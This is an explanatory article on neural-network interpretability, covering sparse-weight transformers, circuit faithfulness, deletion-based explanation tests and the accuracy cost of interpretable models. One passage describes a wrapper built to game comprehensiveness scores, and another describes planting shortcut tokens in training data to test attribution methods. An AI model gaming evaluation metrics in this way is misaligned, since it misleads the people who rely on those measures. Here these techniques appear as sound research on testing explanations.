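A neuron is a single number inside a layer. The network computes it as a weighted sum of the layer's inputs, then usually sets it to zero or close to zero if the sum is negative. Many neurons in ordinary language models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

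A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by making them share. Suppose a layer has two numbers in which to record three concepts:

| Concept | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1 | 0 |
| Price | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Service | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a concept, the next layer multiplies the two numbers by that concept's row and adds the results. If a text mentions only price, the check gives about 1 for price and −0.5 for food and service, and setting negative values to zero removes the false signals. This works well as long as the concepts rarely occur together. But the first number changes for all three concepts, so people can't give it a clear label.

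The −0.5s cause another problem because they connect unrelated concepts. An article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for interpretability research, calls such connections interference weights. These weights don't help the model, but they can be large enough to look as if they have a function.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) measured this kind of mixing in a small language model trained on children's stories. They allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at once, which made most neurons easy to describe. They then trained an ordinary dense layer to imitate a sparse one. Each neuron in the dense layer mixed about 150 of the sparse layer's neurons.

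### Holding most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to prevent the mixing by limiting connections instead of activity. The team, from OpenAI, trained language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron can read from and write to only a few places. The task loss is the usual one for predicting the next token, and there is no interpretability loss. Instead, the program does two things at every training step:

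1. It updates all the weights in the usual way.
2. In each table of weights, it keeps a fixed share with the largest magnitudes and sets the rest to zero.

If a table contains 0.90, −0.05, 0.30 and −0.70 and the share of weights kept is one half, only 0.90 and −0.70 are kept and the other two become zero. A weight at zero can become nonzero again if a later update is large enough. The share starts at 100% and falls gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models it ends at about 1 in 1,000.

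Most of the models had eight layers and trained on Python code written by GPT-4 models. The team also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at most points in the network. One component, a table that adjusts the prediction based on the previous token alone, stayed dense. The table is easy to interpret, and with it the sparse weights don't need to store common pairs of tokens.

### Cutting a model down to one task

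To find out whether the sparse models were easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks that require a choice between two next tokens. In one, the model must choose whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could still do it. A circuit consists of nodes, such as neurons, and edges, which are the nonzero weights between them.

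The search resembles training a selector. The program learns a yes-or-no mask over the nodes by minimising the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes it keeps. It freezes each discarded node at its average value over the training text instead of setting it to zero. The circuit has to reach a task loss of 0.15, which means giving the right token a probability of about 0.86.

The measure of interpretability is then the geometric mean of the number of edges in these circuits, which keeps one huge circuit from dominating the average. At a similar loss on ordinary text, a sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than a dense model's. Removing a circuit's few nodes from the full sparse model severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

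Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a small circuit can still be incomprehensible, so they chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each, working out what every part did.

### How a model closes a string

In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark has to close with one. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works as follows:

1. Near the start of the network, one neuron becomes positive at an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron becomes positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
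2. A later attention head uses the first neuron to decide where to attend, so it attends mainly to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's value from that position to the end of the text.
4. A positive value makes the double mark more likely as the next token, and a negative value makes the single mark more likely.

Suppose the opening mark gets an attention score of 5 and 20 other tokens each get 0. Attention shares are proportional to e raised to the score, so the opening mark receives 148 / (148 + 20) = 88% of the attention. If the second neuron is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head outputs 0.88 or −0.88.

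The main components of this circuit have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, including the 9 that the circuit uses. Gao and colleagues therefore think someone could have found the mechanism by following the edges, without choosing a task first. They are less hopeful about their other two circuits. The main channels that track nested lists have 283 edges, and components that Gao and colleagues left out of their description add another 1,217.

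### A circuit that predicted the model's mistakes

The nested-list circuit gives better evidence of understanding because it led to predictions that the team could test. The model has to close a simple list with one bracket and a list within a list with two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list, so the model relies on an average rather than a count of brackets.

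Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A simple list with one open bracket in ten tokens averages 0.10, and a nested list with two averages 0.20, so the model gets both right. But if the nested list grows to 40 tokens, the average drops to 0.05, and we would expect the model to mistakenly close it with only one bracket. If a comment before a simple list contains an unmatched bracket, two brackets in 11 tokens average 0.18, so the model would probably close the list with two brackets instead of one.

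Gao and colleagues found both mistakes in the sparse model. The long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability. The circuit showed that the model used a poor reason, much as a faithful highlight on "becomes" would for classifier A. Weight sparsity made the shortcut visible, but nothing in the training discouraged the model from learning it.

### What sparsity costs

For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller and predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes circuits smaller and predictions better, because there are more places to put the same number of connections and each neuron has fewer of them. Training on more text lowered the loss on ordinary text but generally made the circuits larger.

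Gao and colleagues also estimate that the models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, so they are inefficient when zeros are scattered among those numbers. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second in the units that handle solid blocks and about 60 trillion in the rest of the chip. Better software could narrow the gap, but the team argues that sparse models of this kind can never be as efficient as dense ones.

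They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a problem that a November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still lists as unsolved. Large parts of even these small models remain uninterpreted, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). In a forum post with the same title as the paper, leogao (2025) says that the method will probably never produce frontier models directly. The main hope is to build a fully understood model about as capable as GPT-3, which might show researchers what to look for in larger ones.

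### Reaching models that already exist

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two side by side with bridges, small networks that translate one model's activations into the other's at each stage. Extra losses penalized inaccurate translations, and also penalized a mixture of sparse and dense layers for predicting different tokens from the dense model alone.

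They then changed a single readable value in the sparse model and used a bridge to carry the change into the dense model. When they altered the value for the type of quotation mark, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit to the value for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These two hand-picked edits to a four-layer model show that the translation can work, but not how often it does.

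Other researchers try to extract sparse circuits from a model that has already been trained, without training a sparse one. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) replace a table of weights with the product of two tables that are mostly zeros. Each intermediate value then depends on a few inputs and affects a few outputs. When the replacements were equally accurate, their circuits needed fewer edges than those from rival methods, and fitting the tables took less than 1% as much data. They also tested a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, but replaced only one of its tables.

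Setting weights to zero after training doesn't always simplify a model. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that removing weights from a trained image classifier made its circuits slightly larger, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points of all nodes. Ordinary networks may also need less simplification than superposition suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the computation of existing language models can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. This fits the findings of Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire, and it makes a hundredfold increase in compute harder to justify.

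### Does the small circuit describe the full model?

The search for a small circuit rewards any set of nodes that does the task, whether or not the full model does it that way. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main experiments with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits, and these looked readable, but Drori found several signs that the circuits weren't faithful to the full model.

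In one test, the circuit had to follow a nonsensical rule: after a sentence like "when leo went to the woods", produce "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. The full model had no reason to have learned this rule, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with more than 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. The search had apparently assembled a new mechanism from the model's existing nodes.

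Some nodes also played different roles in the pruned circuits than in the full model. One node separated questions from statements in a pruned circuit, but its value in the full model did not predict whether a sentence was a question. In another circuit, an attention head spread its attention evenly over the text, although it attended strongly to the name in the full model.

The most telling test used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". A model can predict "him" because the first name is male or because the second is female, and both rules work if the two names always differ in gender. Drori searched for circuits on such sentences 100 times from different starting points and kept the 77 circuits that did the task well. Many of these failed completely when both names had the same gender, while the full model still gave the right pronoun a probability of 0.81 on average.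 The full model must have been using the first name's gender, but the search had often found circuits that used the second name's.

Drori set discarded nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues froze them at their averages. Drori suspects that averages would give more faithful circuits, but with them even choosing "he" or "she" took about 100 nodes. One commenter on the post was surprised, because averages had generally given smaller circuits in their own experiments. Part of the problem comes from normalisation, which rescales each layer's values to a standard size. With most nodes gone, it can amplify a tiny signal into a confident answer. Keeping the full model's scaling made the circuits much larger, but improved their behaviour on same-gender sentences for only one of two models.

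Another reply proposed a stricter test, in which an adversary chooses which of the discarded nodes to switch off to make the circuit fail. This adversary resembles the attacker of Liu, Niu and colleagues. If a circuit works only because the effects of the removed nodes happen to cancel out, the adversary can break it by switching off only some of them. A faithful circuit should mostly withstand this, although, according to the reply, an unrestricted adversary could break faithful circuits too.

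Gao and colleagues had already conceded that their circuits don't meet the strictest standard, which requires that a supposedly irrelevant node could take any value it has on real text without affecting the result. Drori objects to the search rather than to training with sparse weights. The objection is also weaker for the nested-list circuit, because the predicted mistakes appeared in the full model, so the choice of mask could not have caused them.

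### Describing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid the search for circuits altogether. They ask whether a short description can say when a single weight matters, across all the text a model was trained on. For each weight, a program does the following:

1. Set the weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change most.
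2. Show those places to a language model, which writes up to 100 short Python functions that try to describe them.
3. Restore the weight only where a function returns "true" and measure how much of the lost accuracy comes back. Then restore it only where the function returns "false".

Suppose removing the weight raises the model's loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410. If restoring it only where the function is true lowers the loss to 2.3401, that recovers 0.9 of the increase. If restoring it only in the rest of the text lowers the loss to 2.3408, that recovers 0.2. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. A weight passes if its score is at least 0.75 and the function is true for no more than half of the text.

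One weight in the OpenAI model scored about 1, the ideal result, with a function that checks for the words "import" and "from". The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed, first on one new sample of text and then reliably across ten:

| Model | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (OpenAI) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories (Drori) | 17.2% | 9.6% |
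| Dense, simple stories (Drori) | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

(The paper's abstract gives 12 to 31% for sparse models, which matches neither column.)

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which share an architecture and a training set. The sparse model had about six times as many weights that passed reliably as the other. The OpenAI model's higher figure may be partly due to its subject, Python code, which has many fixed keywords. The rates also depend on which language model writes the functions. In one check, they differed by up to about 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

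Most nonzero weights in the sparse models still failed, though some of these may have a clear role that a short function can't express. For one weight in the quotation-mark circuit, the best function that used only the current token scored −0.98, while one that could also use a few earlier tokens scored 0.83. Even a good description specifies only when a weight matters, not what it does. But Drori's objection to pruned circuits doesn't apply, because the researchers test each description in the full model.

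### Few active neurons, fixed word senses and tiny experts

Korznikov and colleagues trained a model that keeps all its weights but limits how many neurons are active. To test readability, they had a language model describe a neuron from the texts that activate it most, then use the description to predict whether the neuron would be active on other texts. These predictions were 86.6% accurate for the sparse model and 60.5% accurate for a dense model with the same task loss; guessing would give 50%. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer to match the dense model's loss. It has only five layers and was trained only on children's stories, so the result may not carry over to broader text.

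Three other designs each make a different part of the computation readable. The survey by Gao, Meng and colleagues describes Backpack language models, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2023. For each word, a Backpack learns several sense vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that capture the word's different meanings. It predicts the next token from a weighted sum of the sense vectors for the words in the text. In an invented example, if a sense of "soup" adds 2.0 to the score for "delicious" at a weight of 1, it adds exactly 1.2 at a weight of 0.6.

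Since the vectors don't depend on context, anyone can inspect a sense once and know what it will promote in every text. Later work edited particular senses to change a model's behaviour on chosen examples without changing much else. But the weights do depend on context, and the sum doesn't explain why they have the values they do. The weights also can't be negative, so in "gimmicky instead of compelling", the model can give the favourable sense of "compelling" less weight but can't reverse its effect. The survey notes that a plain sum may be too simple where meanings interact.

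The B-cos models of Wang, Rao and colleagues also express their output as an exact sum, but of contributions from the input tokens. Unlike a Backpack's sense vectors, a token's contribution changes from one text to the next, and the individual neurons are no easier to name.

MONET (Park et al., 2025) builds on the mixture of experts, a common design in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Ordinary experts are large and still mix unrelated functions. MONET uses hundreds of thousands of small experts, so that each can specialise in something narrow enough to name. It keeps the parameter count down by assembling the experts from shared pieces. For example, two sets of 512 pieces can form 512 × 512 = 262,144 pairs.

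The router is harder to train with so many experts, and it may overuse some and underuse others. Knowing which experts were active also doesn't explain why the router chose them. The survey lists MONET among designs tested only at small or moderate scale.

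## How can one tell whether the reasons really improved?

Many claims that training improved a model's reasons rely on deletion tests. If removing the highlighted words lowers the model's confidence, those words presumably mattered. But the confidence may instead drop because a text with missing words is unlike anything most classifiers saw in training.

### Why broken text misleads

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, illustrate the problem with a classifier that labels single words as positive or negative. The test deletes a word by replacing it with a special mask token. This token does not appear in the task's training data, so the classifier's output for it depends on factors such as the random starting values. Suppose two training runs produce classifiers that both assign "compelling"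 a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one assigns the mask token 0.20 and the other 0.85. The comprehensiveness of "compelling" is then 0.75 in the first run and 0.10 in the second, although the two classifiers may agree on every real word.

Strange input can also leave confidence too high. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word from an input as long as the model's answer stayed the same. They gave one model a passage about Nikola Tesla and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" When they cut the question to "did", the model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. By the usual measure, the drop in confidence, "did" is a more than sufficient rationale, with a score of −0.13. When people received questions shortened this way, their score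 fell from 80.6 to 31.7 out of 100.

Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, because ordinary training never teaches a model to be unsure about nonsense. They trained the model further, rewarding it for spreading its probability evenly across possible answers when it was given the shortened inputs. The shortest questions that preserved its original answers then grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words on average, and accuracy on normal questions did not fall.

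### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much an image classifier's accuracy can drop because altered photographs look unlike the ones it was trained on. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with an average colour, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. But a new classifier trained on the altered photographs reached 63.5%, so most of the useful information was still there.

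Their remedy is ROAR, which stands for "remove and retrain":

1. Use an attribution method to rank the features of every training and test example.
2. Replace the top 10% of features, or some other share, with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training set and measure its accuracy on the altered test set.
4. Compare the drop with the drop after removing random features.

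ROAR was checked on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, using a ranking that put the useless features first. When features were removed in that order without retraining the model, accuracy soon fell, which made the worst possible ranking look good. With ROAR, which retrains the model, accuracy stayed level until all 12 useless features were gone. On three sets of photographs, the basic attribution methods tested, including integrated gradients, did no better than random rankings.

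One problem with ROAR is that it tests a retrained model rather than the one whose reasons are in question. If a review contains both "gimmicky" and "tedious", the new model can learn to use whichever word remains, so a word that mattered to the original model may seem unimportant. Another problem is that the gaps left by removed words can reveal the label if the ranking depends on it, much like the private codes of select-then-predict models.

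### Making missing words familiar

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, fine-tune a model partly on texts with hidden words so that they can run the deletion test on the same model that makes the predictions, without needing a second one. They leave half of the texts in each batch intact. For each text in the other half, they draw a masking rate between 0% and 100% and hide that share of the words at random.

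The experiments tested this method with RoBERTa on 16 datasets, using five random starts each. Accuracy on intact text did not fall, though training took somewhat longer, up to about twice as many passes through the data. The larger version of RoBERTa sometimes failed to train properly on two artificial tasks. When every word was hidden, ordinarily trained models did worse than always guessing the most common label, while models trained with this method roughly matched that guess.

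The researchers also checked test texts whose gaps were chosen by an explanation, since these differ from random gaps. They used a statistical test to compare the model's internal values on these texts with its values on randomly masked texts. The test often flagged the explanation-masked texts as unusual after ordinary fine-tuning, but almost never after masked fine-tuning.

To score an attribution method, they hid the top-ranked words, recalculated the ranking, hid more words, and continued until none were left. The score compares the loss of accuracy with the loss from hiding random words. Zero means no better than random, and 100 means that the first step removed everything useful. These are some of the scores:

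| Attribution method | Film-review sentences (SST-2) | Artificial reasoning task (bAbI-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the slope | 40 | 96 |
| Slope × input, with sign | −12 | 66 |
| Integrated gradients, ignoring sign | 45 | 98 |
| Hiding one word at a time, ignoring sign | 55 | 96 |
| Hiding one word at a time, with sign | 171 | 136 |
| Search for the most damaging order | 187 | 139 |

Scores can exceed 100 because a signed method separates words that support the label from words that oppose it. Hiding only the supporting words can make the model predict the opposite label, which is worse than guessing. The last method directly optimises for the test, so its lead is weak evidence of whether people would find its explanations useful.

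Madsen, Reddy and Chandar conclude that masked fine-tuning makes explanations more faithful and makes their faithfulness easier to measure. The claim about measurement has better support. They could not fairly compare their models with ordinary ones, because the test isn't valid for ordinary models.

Hase, Xie and Bansal had proposed a similar remedy, adding a copy of each training text with 50% to 95% of its words removed. With this training, accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, and explanations often scored worse. LIME's comprehensiveness fell on all five datasets in the main comparison, for example from 52.0 to 36.3 points on a set of yes-or-no questions. Part of the original score had probably come from the model's erratic behavior on texts with missing words. This slightly strengthens the case for VMASK, which also hides words during training but scored higher than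 ordinary models.

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs point out that Steerling's pretraining has the same benefit at a much larger scale.

### What sufficiency measures

Even when a model is used to the gaps that deletion leaves, a deletion score may not measure what its name suggests. A low sufficiency score seems to show that a rationale is informative. Kamp and colleagues tested whether such rationales are also the most useful in training, using the four models and 14 tasks from their experiments on human marks.

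A dataset's average sufficiency was not significantly related to the benefit of training on its marks. The clearest sign of a relation was a correlation of −0.49 for BERT, but the comparison covered only six tasks, too few to detect anything but a very strong link. Sufficiency also didn't predict how easily a model could learn to find the marked words.

Kamp and colleagues also looked at individual texts, comparing the 10% with the highest sufficiency scores, whose rationales should be the least informative, with the 10% with the lowest. More surprisingly, on the task where marks had helped each model most, all four models labelled the high-scoring texts correctly more often than the low-scoring ones. The gap was 75 percentage points for GPT-Neo and 62 for BERT, but only nine for Pythia and one for ModernBERT.

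They conclude that sufficiency reflects the influence of the words around the rationale and suggest calling the measure "contextual impact". In one example, a model was more confident that a review was positive when it received only "the greatest family-oriented" than when it received the full sentence, because the other words shifted its prediction toward negative.

Arithmetic alone may explain some of the pattern. Their example uses the probability of the correct label. If all the scores do, then with two labels a score of 0.6 is possible only if the model assigned the correct label a probability of at least 0.6 on the full text, and so predicted correctly, while a score of −0.6 is possible only if it predicted wrongly. The practical advice still holds, because a low score can result from a strong rationale, weak surroundings or a model that was wrong about the full text.

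### Different starts, different reasons

Comparing the highlights of one ordinary model and one trained with an interpretability loss is not enough to credit the loss with any difference. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) show why in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*. They trained pairs of classifiers with the same data, settings and pretrained language model, varying only the random starting values of the layers added on top. The two classifiers in a pair gave the same label to the vast majority of texts.

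For texts on which a pair agreed, the researchers took the top 25% of words according to each classifier and divided the number of words on both lists by the number on either. Two lists of four words that share three would score 3/5, or 60%. They also compared each trained classifier with one whose added layers had never been trained. The table gives averages over four datasets and four language models:

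| Attribution method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 68% | 69% |
| Slope, averaged over noisy copies | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP (varies the input) | 65% | 29% |

The left column doesn't prove that the explanations were wrong. Two classifiers can really rely on different words, especially when several words in a review support the same label, as Zafar and colleagues acknowledge. The right column is more damaging. If a slope picks out much the same words before and after the added layers learn the task, it probably reflects the pretrained language model more than the decision. ("Untrained" is a slight exaggeration, because only the added layers were random.)

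Testing an interpretability loss requires several training runs with it and several without, and the difference between the two groups has to exceed the variation within them. Kamp and colleagues found that training on human marks didn't reliably make the predictions of different runs agree more.

### Training on the measure

Some methods, such as IvRA, train directly on the deletion measures. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) shows how far such a score can rise without the reasons improving. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise it.

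They put a wrapper around a finished classifier that detects whether a text is complete, consists only of the highlighted words, or has had them removed. The wrapper passes complete texts to the original classifier. It outputs full confidence in the predicted label when given only the highlighted words, and zero confidence when given only the remaining words.

Suppose the classifier is 0.7 confident that "I like this movie. The acting is great." is positive, and 0.4 confident without the highlighted words. Comprehensiveness is 0.3. The wrapper lowers the second figure to 0, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.7, the highest value possible for this text. On a set of film reviews, the scores changed as follows:

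| Source of the highlighted words | Comprehensiveness, original | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random choice | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The classifier's score for correct labels stayed at 92.4 throughout, and the highlights on complete texts did not change. Random words scored higher with the wrapper than LIME did without it.

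Hsia and colleagues built this trick on purpose, and nobody has shown that IvRA's training leads to it. But a loss based on comprehensiveness rewards a model for reacting to gaps, whether or not the missing words mattered. Training a model on text with gaps doesn't remove every such loophole. EVAL-X, an earlier check, uses a separate model trained on randomly masked text to judge whether a rationale supports the label. Hsia and colleagues found that simple schemes for encoding the label in which words are selected could get top scores from EVAL-X.

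### Checks that training did not optimise

A better test starts from a model whose reason is already known. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, create one by planting a shortcut:

1. Copy some real texts, insert made-up tokens, and set each copy's label according to the tokens. Add the copies to the training data.
2. Train a classifier and confirm that it labels nearly 100% of new planted texts correctly.
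3. Confirm that a classifier trained without the copies gets only 50% of them right, so nothing else in these texts gives the label away.
4. Check whether an attribution method ranks the planted tokens at the top.

They used three kinds of shortcut: a single token, a token that counts only if another is present, and a pair whose order determines the label. The table shows what share of the planted tokens each method put at the top for film-review sentences:

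| Model and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, size of the slope | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| BERT, slope × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| LSTM, size of the slope | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| LSTM, slope × input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

No method was best for both networks, and success on a single token didn't guarantee success on a pair. The size of the slope was almost perfect for BERT here, but it did much worse than hiding words in the masked fine-tuning experiments, which used RoBERTa, a close relative. The test here measures whether a method finds a single decisive clue, while the masked fine-tuning test measures whether it ranks all the evidence in an ordinary text. A method could be good at only one of these.

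Researchers can also plant shortcuts to test a training method, as Ross and colleagues did with the grey squares in their digit images. But natural shortcuts may be subtler, and a method may remove only the planted ones.

When nobody can plant a shortcut, a developer can at least keep some measures out of training, such as the comparison with human marks that revealed IvRA's side effects.

### Can people predict the model better?

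An explanation that accurately describes a model should help people predict what the model will do. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of prediction. In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output for an input. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees one input with its output and explanation, then predicts the output for an altered version of that input.

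In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran both tests with 32 students and collected over 2,100 predictions. The models classified sentences from film reviews and predicted people's incomes from tables of personal data. In the forward test, students first studied 16 examples without explanations and predicted the model's output for new ones. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again. The researchers balanced the examples between correct and incorrect outputs, so a student who always gave the right answer would match the model only half the time.

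On film reviews, students started at 62.7%. None of the five kinds of explanation made a clear difference:

| Explanation | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | ±9.6 |
| Anchor (a rule that nearly fixes the output) | +1.7 | ±9.4 |
| Prototype (the most similar learned example) | +3.7 | ±9.7 |
| Steps that would change the label | −1.9 | ±13.3 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | ±11.1 |

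LIME helped with the income model, by 11.3 points, and prototypes helped in the counterfactual tests, by 9.5 points across both kinds of data. These were the only two significant results among 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one. The margins of error were wide, so the study could also have missed a useful effect of several points. Students' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped, so a satisfaction survey can't replace the test.

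Newer studies address the same question for written explanations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 people GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions and asked them to predict its answers to altered versions of the questions. With GPT-4's explanations, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700.

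People did better when an explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. Sometimes a convincing detail misled them. One participant learned that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, concluded that it would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people understand the model, but in their data the explanations mostly made people more confident.

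Language models acting as judges benefited much more, by about 15 points for a stronger judge and 31 for a weaker one. When GPT-4's first answer was wrong, its explanation also made the judges less likely to predict that it would repeat that answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) likewise trains a second model to stand in for people, citing earlier evidence that scores from such models agree with human evaluations. But Hong and Roth's judge agreed with people on only about 60% of predictions, and chance agreement would be 50%, so a gain for a judge is weak evidence of a gain for people.

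Both human studies compare having an explanation with not having one. To support a claim about training, a study must also compare people working with the ordinary model and people working with the specially trained one. Plumb and colleagues made that comparison in their house-price study, but not for text.

### Matching the check to the claim

A test of one claim can be irrelevant to another. A shortcut-removal method, for example, may pass its test even if its highlights are poor. These are the checks that fit the main kinds of claim:

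| Claim | Suitable check | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| The highlighted words determined the prediction | Hide them in a model trained on random gaps, and compare with hiding random words | A deletion score that the model was trained to raise |
| Training removed a known shortcut | Change or scramble the shortcut in new texts and compare predictions | A lower attribution on the shortcut |
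| An explanation method can reveal unknown shortcuts | Plant several kinds, for the same type of model | Success with a single planted word |
| The model uses reasons people accept | Compare with human marks, then change the marked words and check the prediction | Agreement with the marks alone |
| A named concept means what it says | Have people correct its values and check whether predictions improve | Accurate labels from the full model |
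| The improvement comes from the training method | Repeat both kinds of training from several random starts | One pair of models |
| The explanations help people | Have people predict the model's behaviour on new inputs | Ratings, confidence or a language-model judge |

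## Must an inspectable model be less accurate?

Training for inspectable reasons narrows the choice of models. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, work out what follows from this alone, whatever "interpretable" means. Let H be all the models a program could learn, and H_I the ones that people would accept as interpretable. Every member of H_I also belongs to H, so

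lowest training loss in H ≤ lowest training loss in H_I

The best interpretable model may match the best model overall, but it can't beat it. Likewise, if a model has the lowest possible task loss, adding a penalty can't lead to a lower one, whatever the value of λ.

This applies to training data, but users care about new data. Error on new data has two parts: the lowest error that any model in the class could reach, and the extra error from training on a limited sample. Narrowing the class can raise the first part but not lower it. It often lowers the second, because a smaller class has fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the sample. Suppose the best unrestricted model would get 5% of new reviews wrong, but training on 1,000 reviews finds one that gets 12% wrong. The best interpretable model would get 7% wrong, and training on the same reviews finds one that gets 10% wrong. The constraint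 then improves accuracy by two points. With a million training reviews, the second part nearly vanishes for both, and the constraint lowers accuracy by about two points.

The second part doesn't always fall when the class is simpler, though. Standard bounds on it are proportional to √(C/m), where C measures the capacity of the class and m is the number of examples, but to C/m if the class contains a nearly perfect model. With 10,000 examples and ignoring constant factors, the bound is 0.01 for an unrestricted class with C = 100 that contains a nearly perfect model, and 0.05 for an interpretable class with C = 25 that doesn't.

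### What a constraint takes away and what it adds

Constraining a model to make it inspectable can lower its accuracy by removing information that the task needs. Gao and colleagues' survey describes this as the usual weakness of a strict concept bottleneck, whose list of concepts may leave out something relevant. A constraint can also use up capacity, because a network that has to keep each concept separate can't use superposition to store three concepts in two numbers. The reasons people supply may also be incomplete, as when the annotator didn't mark the sentence naming a film company's owner.

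Even when an accurate, readable model exists, training may not find it. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule "A or B or C", where each letter stands for a set of yes-or-no facts that must all hold. No efficient program can learn such rules in this form in general, unless RP = NP, an equality in complexity theory that is widely doubted. An efficient program can learn an equivalent form of every such rule, which is a long list of conditions that must all hold. Each condition is an "or" of three facts, so with 20 facts there are up to 40³ = 64,000 conditions. The long form gives the same answers, but hardly anyone could read it. It also takes more training examples to learn, so requiring the short form reduces the data needed but increases the computation.

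But a constraint can also reduce overfitting, as in the example of the 1,000 reviews, and block shortcuts. Readable models also help people correct their data. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The team made larger gains when it could interpret the results, correct the data and try again.

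### Raising λ from zero

The following invented example shows a cost and a benefit in the same classifier. An opinion word occurs in 80% of film reviews and points to the right label 90% of the time. The shortcut word "becomes" occurs in 95% of the negative reviews and 5% of the positive ones. On a second website, those figures are 60% and 40%. The classifier adds up a weight for each clue, and training minimises

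task loss + λ × |weight on "becomes"|

Assume that the two clues are independent once the label is known, and that the training data are unlimited, so overfitting plays no part.

| λ | Weight on opinion word | Weight on "becomes" | Task loss | Accuracy, familiar site | Accuracy, second site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 2.94 | 0.135 | 95% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 1.68 | 1.82 | 0.158 | 95% | 60% |
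| 0.1 | 1.67 | 1.22 | 0.202 | 91% | 84% |
| 0.3 | 2.20 | 0 | 0.399 | 82% | 82% |

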